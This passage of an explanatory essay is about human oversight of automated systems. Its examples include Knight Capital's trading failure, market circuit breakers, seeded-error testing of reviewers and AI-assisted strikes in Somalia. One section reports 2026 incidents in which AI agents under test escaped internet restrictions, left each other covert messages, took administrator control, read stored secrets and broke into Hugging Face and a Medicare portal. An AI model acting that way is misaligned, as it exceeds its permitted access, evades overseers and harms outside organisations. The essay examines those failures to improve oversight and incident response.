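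Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them. In its press release, the SEC acknowledges that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, but says they were an opportunity to fix the problem.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse with the wrong repair. A technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers. According to the SEC's order, staff removed the new code from the other seven, which made those servers malfunction as well. The SEC also criticised Knight for lacking adequate procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. Switching off the router would have been safer than repairing it while it was still trading, so a stop procedure should put shutdown before diagnosis. This sequence doesn't suit every system, since an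 aircraft's flight controls, for example, need a safe state to fall back on.

### Stops decided in advance

A software limit can stop a system without waiting for a person to notice a problem and decide what to do. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A router often splits one customer order into several smaller ones, so some difference is normal. If Knight had allowed 100 outgoing orders for each of the 212 customer orders, and each outgoing order had led to about one trade, the router would have reached the limit within about 14 seconds, at a cost of around $2.4 million.

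Stock exchanges use similar limits, known as circuit breakers. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These two pauses don't apply late in the afternoon. If the index falls 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. Because the rules set when trading stops and when it resumes, nobody has to argue about either during a panic. American markets halted four times in March 2020.

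A badly chosen limit can create new problems. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that, after the first halt, traders apparently rushed to sell before the second could trap them. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme.

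A circuit breaker also trips only in response to the quantity it measures. The market-wide halt depends on a fall in the S&P 500, which barely moved that day, so it could not have stopped Knight. For an AI agent, a useful circuit breaker might trip when the agent deletes more than a set number of files or first tries to contact an outside address, as long as the agent can't change these conditions.

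### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for help with cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI was running with some safeguards switched off. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Events | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
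| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left each other messages on an internal server | An OpenAI team saw signs of both at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed under the agents' activity | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control and took the server offline |
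| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests on a rebuilt server | Leaders of incident response did not yet grasp that agents were communicating |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, six minutes after midnight | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion that week |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
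| 19 July | A new alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face, blocked the test and then informed the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of research models involved | It found and shut down one remaining version on 29 July |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents four days before OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents they were. The attack had been over for six days when OpenAI's alert came on 19 July. The alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI noticed the attack only when it investigated that activity.

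Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The clearest came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. On-call staff responding to an alert confirmed that agents were misusing an internal server to communicate and probe the network, but judged that the test could continue. Over a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board these staff had found, and OpenAI decided to restart without information that lower-level staff already had.

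OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the escape routes it knew about before the restart on 7 July. But the agents were still looking for ways out, and soon found another. Fixing the known faults isn't enough to justify a restart when the system can search for new ones.

OpenAI points out that this is easier to see in hindsight. Outside scrutiny of the earlier decisions is also limited. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the advice of 27 June and the response on 19 July.

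On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. In that time, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI has since set time limits for responding to alerts from software that monitors its models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under these limits, staff would have paused the tests on 19 July by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets.

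Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop the one that was running. OpenAI is also working on a rule that would have software end a test if on-call staff don't respond within a short time. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack, but it designed that monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

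### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

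OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They began to validate the report after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day.

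Eighty-eight days passed between the intrusion and the shutdown. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and 29 more to report it, and Services Australia then took between five and six days to act. The agent was no longer in the portal, so the harm didn't grow as steadily as Knight's losses, but anyone else who found the weakness could still have used it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted that the breach might not have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

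Escalation inside the government was also slow. The minister's advisers heard about the incident on 17 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Services Australia rated the impact "low", which was reasonable considering only the data. But an AI agent breaking into a government system by itself was new in Australia, and other agencies might have been exposed to the same agents. Escalation rules based only on the damage so far will miss cases like this, so novelty should be a separate trigger.

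Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, and had learned that it is better to inform them "even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. OpenAI now notifies affected parties at once, and Kwon said it had alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours.

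Some early warnings will be wrong, and each one takes up the recipient's time. These drawbacks would have been small in this case, because Services Australia could have taken a statistics portal offline for a few days in August without much harm to anyone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In 2026, the word "pause" was used for very different measures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first blocked the test during which the attack had happened. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it. According to the technical report, OpenAI decides separately whether to restart each workload, with restrictions on the environment, network access and prompts, and with monitoring and review.

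In August OpenAI announced a wider pause. For two weeks it stopped training the models it was preparing for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

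In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to a post on 31 August, it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. No particular incident triggered its later decision to delay pre-training until at least January 2027.

The conditions for restarting a system are harder to judge than the stops. If a company says it will restart when it is "confident", that can mean that a new safeguard has survived weeks of attempts to defeat it, or that managers want to get back to work. A fixed date makes the length of the pause clear but doesn't show whether the work is finished. A company could set a minimum pause and also publish the test that must be passed before it restarts.

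### Legal deadlines for reporting

Lawmakers have started to set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. The table applies the main deadlines to the Medicare incident, as if each had covered it and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August.

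| | Deadline | In force | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, for companies that signed | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 | 27 August |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three deadlines. OpenAI would probably have met them in the Hugging Face case, where it told the public the day after it linked its agents to the attack, although a public statement isn't the same as a formal report.

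The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health or property. The AI Act will set similar deadlines for makers of high-risk systems once their postponed duties take effect.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. California's law mainly covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It probably would not cover an agent reading unpublished Medicare statistics. In the EU, it is unclear how far the duty to report extends to research models that a company never puts on the market, although the Hugging Face attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

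The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so none of them would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion. A developer that rarely checks its old test runs will find few incidents to report. Lawmakers could require such checks at fixed intervals, though they would be expensive. Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review.

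Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting rules, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The American and European rules require reports to public authorities, and the Medicare case is a good reason to require notice to the affected organisation as well. Only Services Australia could take its portal offline, and a report to an office in California would not have prompted it to do so.

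## Testing whether the oversight works

An organisation can assign decision rights, give its operators enough time and rehearse its stop procedure, and still not know whether anyone would catch a bad output. The most direct way to find out is to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers place among real outputs to measure how often operators catch them.

Airports have tested their screeners for years. Software adds pictures of guns and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags, then displays a message saying it was a test. Undercover testers also try to carry fake weapons through checkpoints. In 2015, testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. The checkpoints had trained staff with the authority to stop a passenger, so a review of the written procedures would have revealed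 little about these failures.

### A test that could fail

Before the test begins, the organisation should set the pass mark and decide what will happen if staff fail. For instance, it could allow staff to miss at most 5% of the seeded errors, and halve the number of outputs the system produces until they meet that mark. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes the result can say that the errors were unrealistic.

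Testers need to record the share of errors that staff catch, the share of good outputs they refuse, how long they take, and whether each refusal takes effect. The first two are h and f in the formula for what a reviewer adds. Measuring f takes extra work because staff refuse real outputs as well as test cases, and somebody has to establish which of the real ones were right. Testers have to check whether a refusal took effect at the place where the output was sent, because a clerk may reject a payment on the screen an hour after the bank has received the file.

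The people who normally do the work should take the test, at their usual speed and with their usual queue. The seeded errors should be rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A test in which one output in five is wrong will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in their normal work.

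The best errors to plant in a test are mistakes the system has made before, with the details changed. Some should be omissions, such as a suspicious payment left unflagged.

### How many errors to plant

If staff miss 5% of errors on average, the chance that they catch all of 60 seeded errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if they miss none of the 60, testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 5%. When there are no misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeded errors, so showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 seeded errors. One miss among 60 raises the limit from 5% to 7.7%, and three misses raise it to 12.4%.

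If testers require a perfect score, a team that misses only 1% of errors will still fail a test with 60 planted errors about 45% of the time. Testers can instead plant 153 errors and allow up to three misses. Passing this test also shows that the miss rate is below 5%, and the same team would pass 93% of the time.

Detecting bad oversight takes far fewer seeded errors. If staff miss half of all errors, the chance that they catch ten in a row is about one in a thousand. Ten would also have been enough to show that Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command. An organisation with little money could start with ten and plant more only if staff catch them all.

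A high overall catch rate can hide a weakness with one kind of error or one operator. If 50 of the 60 errors are easy and 10 are hard, catching all ten hard ones shows only that the miss rate for hard errors is below 26%. Likewise, if six operators each see ten errors, the test reveals little about any one operator. The calculation also treats the 60 results as independent, which they aren't if one tired operator produces most of the misses.

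Seeded errors can also help to estimate how many real ones got through. The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed this for finding bugs in programs in the 1970s:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found × seeded errors planted / seeded errors found

If reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded errors and 20 real ones, there were probably about 25 real errors, of which 5 remain. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones. If they are harder to find, more than 5 remain.

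### Planting errors in live work

A seeded error that nobody catches can do the same harm as a real one. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system of the American air defence command, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off before officers established from satellite and radar data that no missiles were coming.

In an office, testers can reduce the danger by inventing whole cases instead of altering real ones. Changing a real claimant's file could delay rent money for someone who never agreed to the test. An invented claimant's payments can go to a bank account the office owns, so a wrong decision harms nobody and testers can see whether the money arrived. A second person should keep a list of the invented cases and remove them all afterwards.

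Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, though not when, and that it will use the results to repair the oversight arrangement, not to punish individuals. An analyst who could lose a promotion over one missed planted error has good reason to refuse anything slightly odd, which raises f. Operators may also mistake a real alarm for a test, so the instruction should be to treat every case as real until somebody with access to the list of planted errors says otherwise.

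A headquarters should test its staff in an exercise, using old cases on a copy of the system that has no link to weapons or to other headquarters. Nobody should plant false targets in a system that sends out aircraft, because a false report can spread widely before anyone withdraws it, as the one about the Chinese ship did. Staff usually know they are in an exercise and are probably more alert than on a quiet night, so their score is likely to be better than their real performance. A long exercise on an ordinary shift, with few errors in the cases, will reduce the difference. A team that fails even under these conditions should not be approving strikes.

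### Figures that look reassuring

Most organisations already have figures that are easier to collect, most commonly the refusal rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers refuse. But a refusal rate of 1% could mean that the system makes errors in 1% of its outputs and reviewers catch them all, or that it makes errors in 10% and reviewers catch one in ten. Setting a target for refusals doesn't help, since reviewers can meet it by refusing good outputs.

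A signed log shows that someone clicked, and perhaps when, but not that they reviewed the case. The time the case spent on screen is slightly better evidence. Two seconds is too short to read a file, but the reviewer may have spent part of a ten-minute session on the phone. Manheim and Homewood note that auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit can establish what happened. An auditor, like a second reviewer, should therefore start from the original evidence.

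A low number of complaints is weak evidence that oversight works, because the people affected may not know whom to complain to. A year without an accident is also weak evidence if accidents are rare. If a system had a 20% chance of a serious accident each year, four out of five organisations using it would have none that year.

### Three accounts of effective oversight

A test shows how often oversight fails, but to find out why, an organisation needs a list of things that can go wrong. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which Faas and colleagues summarise. An overseer needs causal power (the means to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (which a drunk or exhausted person lacks) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

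Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is an effective overseer if and only if they meet all four conditions. Requiring all four is useful because an organisation then can't make up for a missing power with more training. But knowledge and self-control come in degrees, and an office can't tell from the four conditions how much is enough.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also separate three things the overseer's knowledge depends on: whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. A strike can go wrong because a satellite image is missing, because nobody opens it, or because somebody misreads it, and each problem needs a different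 fix.

The framework has three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. The seminar's participants also wrote a template for documenting this oversight and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That finding is useful, but the exercise didn't measure how many errors overseers catch, and Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight as an unsolved problem.

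The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), published by its data protection supervisor, lists twelve assumptions that it considers flawed. Two are about technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its makers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about people and machines together:

- automation doesn't influence human judgement;
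- a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system;
- operators have the authority to decide;
- people and machines work better in combination;
- operators have suitable ways to override the system;
- transparency and explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.

The last three assumptions are that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. Some of the twelve assumptions are true in some organisations, but it is a mistake to rely on them without checking. A seeded-error test can check several at once.

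### The checklist in a benefits office

Suppose a town's benefits office uses software that recommends stopping payments to people who no longer seem eligible. Six caseworkers handle 1,000 recommendations a week, and a payment stops only if one of them confirms the recommendation. They confirm 97%, according to the office's monthly report.

Over three weeks, the office mixes 60 invented claims, all wrongly marked for stopping, with 3,000 real ones. The caseworkers catch 33 of the 60. They also reject 90 real recommendations, and a senior colleague re-examines these and finds that the software was wrong in 30 cases. By Mills' formula, the software made about 55 real errors, so around 25 people wrongly lost their money in those three weeks while the monthly report still showed 97%.

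The table combines the three accounts into one checklist and gives the office's results.

| Question | Condition | What the office found |
|---|---|---|
| Does a refusal change the outcome in time? | Causal power | The bank file left at 3 p.m., too early for 8 of the 33 refusals |
| Can reviewers see the facts that would expose an error? | Information available | Claimants' letters were in another program |
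| Do they notice and understand those facts? | Information noticed and interpreted | They caught 17 of 20 mix-ups of names, 12 of 20 old addresses and 4 of 20 misread irregular earnings |
| Are they alert, with enough time? | Self-control | They missed 9 of 30 errors before lunch and 18 of 30 after it |
| Do they have a reason to look for errors? | Fitting intentions | A weekly ranking counted closed cases, and only refusals needed a form |
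| Does the system hand over unusual cases? | Assumption about technology | It was as confident about irregular earnings as about anything else |
| Does the combination beat the caseworkers or the software alone? | Assumption about teamwork | Nobody had measured the caseworkers without the software |
| Does anyone look for patterns? | Systemic layer | Nobody had compared errors by type of claim |
| Can someone outside the team order a change? | Compliance layer | The data protection officer could, but saw only the 97% |
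| Can the people affected report an error? | Feedback, a TechDispatch remedy | The letter to claimants didn't mention the software |

Staff caught 33 of the 60 errors (55%), but the arrangement prevented only 25 (42%), because the payments for eight invented claims stopped even though a caseworker had rejected the recommendation. If the office had filled in the table from its written procedures, it would still have answered yes to the first question, since every caseworker has a reject button.

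Sending the bank file later is the easiest repair and doesn't require anyone to change how they work. Next, the office could send all claims with irregular earnings to its most experienced caseworker, with the letters attached. The difference between morning and afternoon is less certain. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty even if the time of day made no difference, and an office that compares enough things will find some such gap. After the repairs, the office should repeat the test with new seeds, because caseworkers may remember some of the old ones.

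### US strikes in Somalia after Maven

A seeded-error test doesn't show whether fewer people come to harm. Figures on harm could, but they are scarce and hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, examines US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there. Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find targets in drone video and other data. It reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

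The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises the version of the analysis in The Intercept. The last row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
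| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from around 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

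The counts are uncertain. Airwars rates a report "fair" if it finds two or more credible sources and signs of likely military action nearby (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that it rates fair or that US forces have confirmed. The November analysis has a higher minimum, 104, for only four of those years, so it presumably includes weaker reports. US forces confirm five deaths in the whole campaign. If that count is right, almost none of the comparison holds, but independent monitors have found far more deaths.

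Other things changed besides Maven. Shortly before it arrived, Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without AI. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation of 884 air operations, which links civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm they may accept. That investigation also used Airwars data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

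Separating these causes would require knowing which strikes used AI. A US military spokesperson said this year that the military has "no way of knowing" this for specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). With records of AI use, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. They could also compare Somalia with a place where the rules loosened but Maven hadn't arrived. More recent strikes may be even harder to study because the US command for Africa no longer gives complete information after strikes and sometimes omits any casualty assessment, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

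Shabibi therefore seems right that there is no evidence of Maven reducing harm, but the data don't show that it increased harm either. Palantir, which supplies the system, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology helps protect civilians. The Somalia figures don't support that claim. They also don't show whether the people approving strikes caught any of the software's errors. A seeded-error exercise could have measured this before Maven went into use.

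A 2019 strike in Syria shows why detection alone isn't enough. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The detection was correct, but it didn't show who was inside the vehicle. Shabibi doesn't report what else the commander checked.

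### Should the rules demand proof?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software in public administration. He argues that they share two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, since they defer to the software's bad advice and override its good advice. Second, by assuming that people can provide it, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer any criticism of the software by saying that a person makes the final decision, and if that person makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame them.

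In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court reasoned partly along these lines when it allowed judges to consider a score from a secret commercial formula that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court required written warnings about the formula's limits and relied on judges to weigh the score properly. It didn't ask for evidence that judges who read the warnings can tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one.

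Green would reverse the burden of proof by making agencies justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt a system. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but doesn't set a score that these overseers must reach.

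One reply is that some review is better than none. A reviewer who catches only 20% of errors still spares 20 of every 100 people the system would have wronged. This is a good argument if the agency would use the system anyway. But suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the clerks it replaces were wrong in 6%. Review that catches 20% of the software's errors lowers its error rate to 8%, which is still worse than the clerks' rate. If the promise of review persuaded the agency to buy the software, the result is more errors than before. Much of the disagreement between Green and his critics therefore depends on what would have happened without the oversight requirement.

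Critics can also say that proof takes a lot of work and goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model. For the benefits office, the work is modest. If each invented claim takes an hour to write and five minutes to review, the test takes about 65 hours, plus the time to re-examine refusals. Testing is harder for a headquarters that plans ten strikes a year, because it can't hide 60 false cases among them, and an exercise only approximates real conditions. Gaube and colleagues also warn that legal requirements for oversight are difficult to turn into testable criteria. A strict demand for proof could therefore block useful systems because nobody has agreed on the test.

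Human review can also have value that error counts don't measure. A claimant may want to explain her situation to someone who can change the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep a right to a human hearing, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the hearing makes the software safe.

Because testing is expensive, the amount of proof required should depend on the possible harm, but some proof should still be required. Almost any office can run a test with ten seeded errors, and a bad result would be enough to delay a launch. For strikes, where an undetected error kills people, a headquarters should have to pass a demanding exercise first and repeat it after every major software change. An agency that can't test its reviewers at all can still employ them, but it should have to justify the system as though they would catch nothing.
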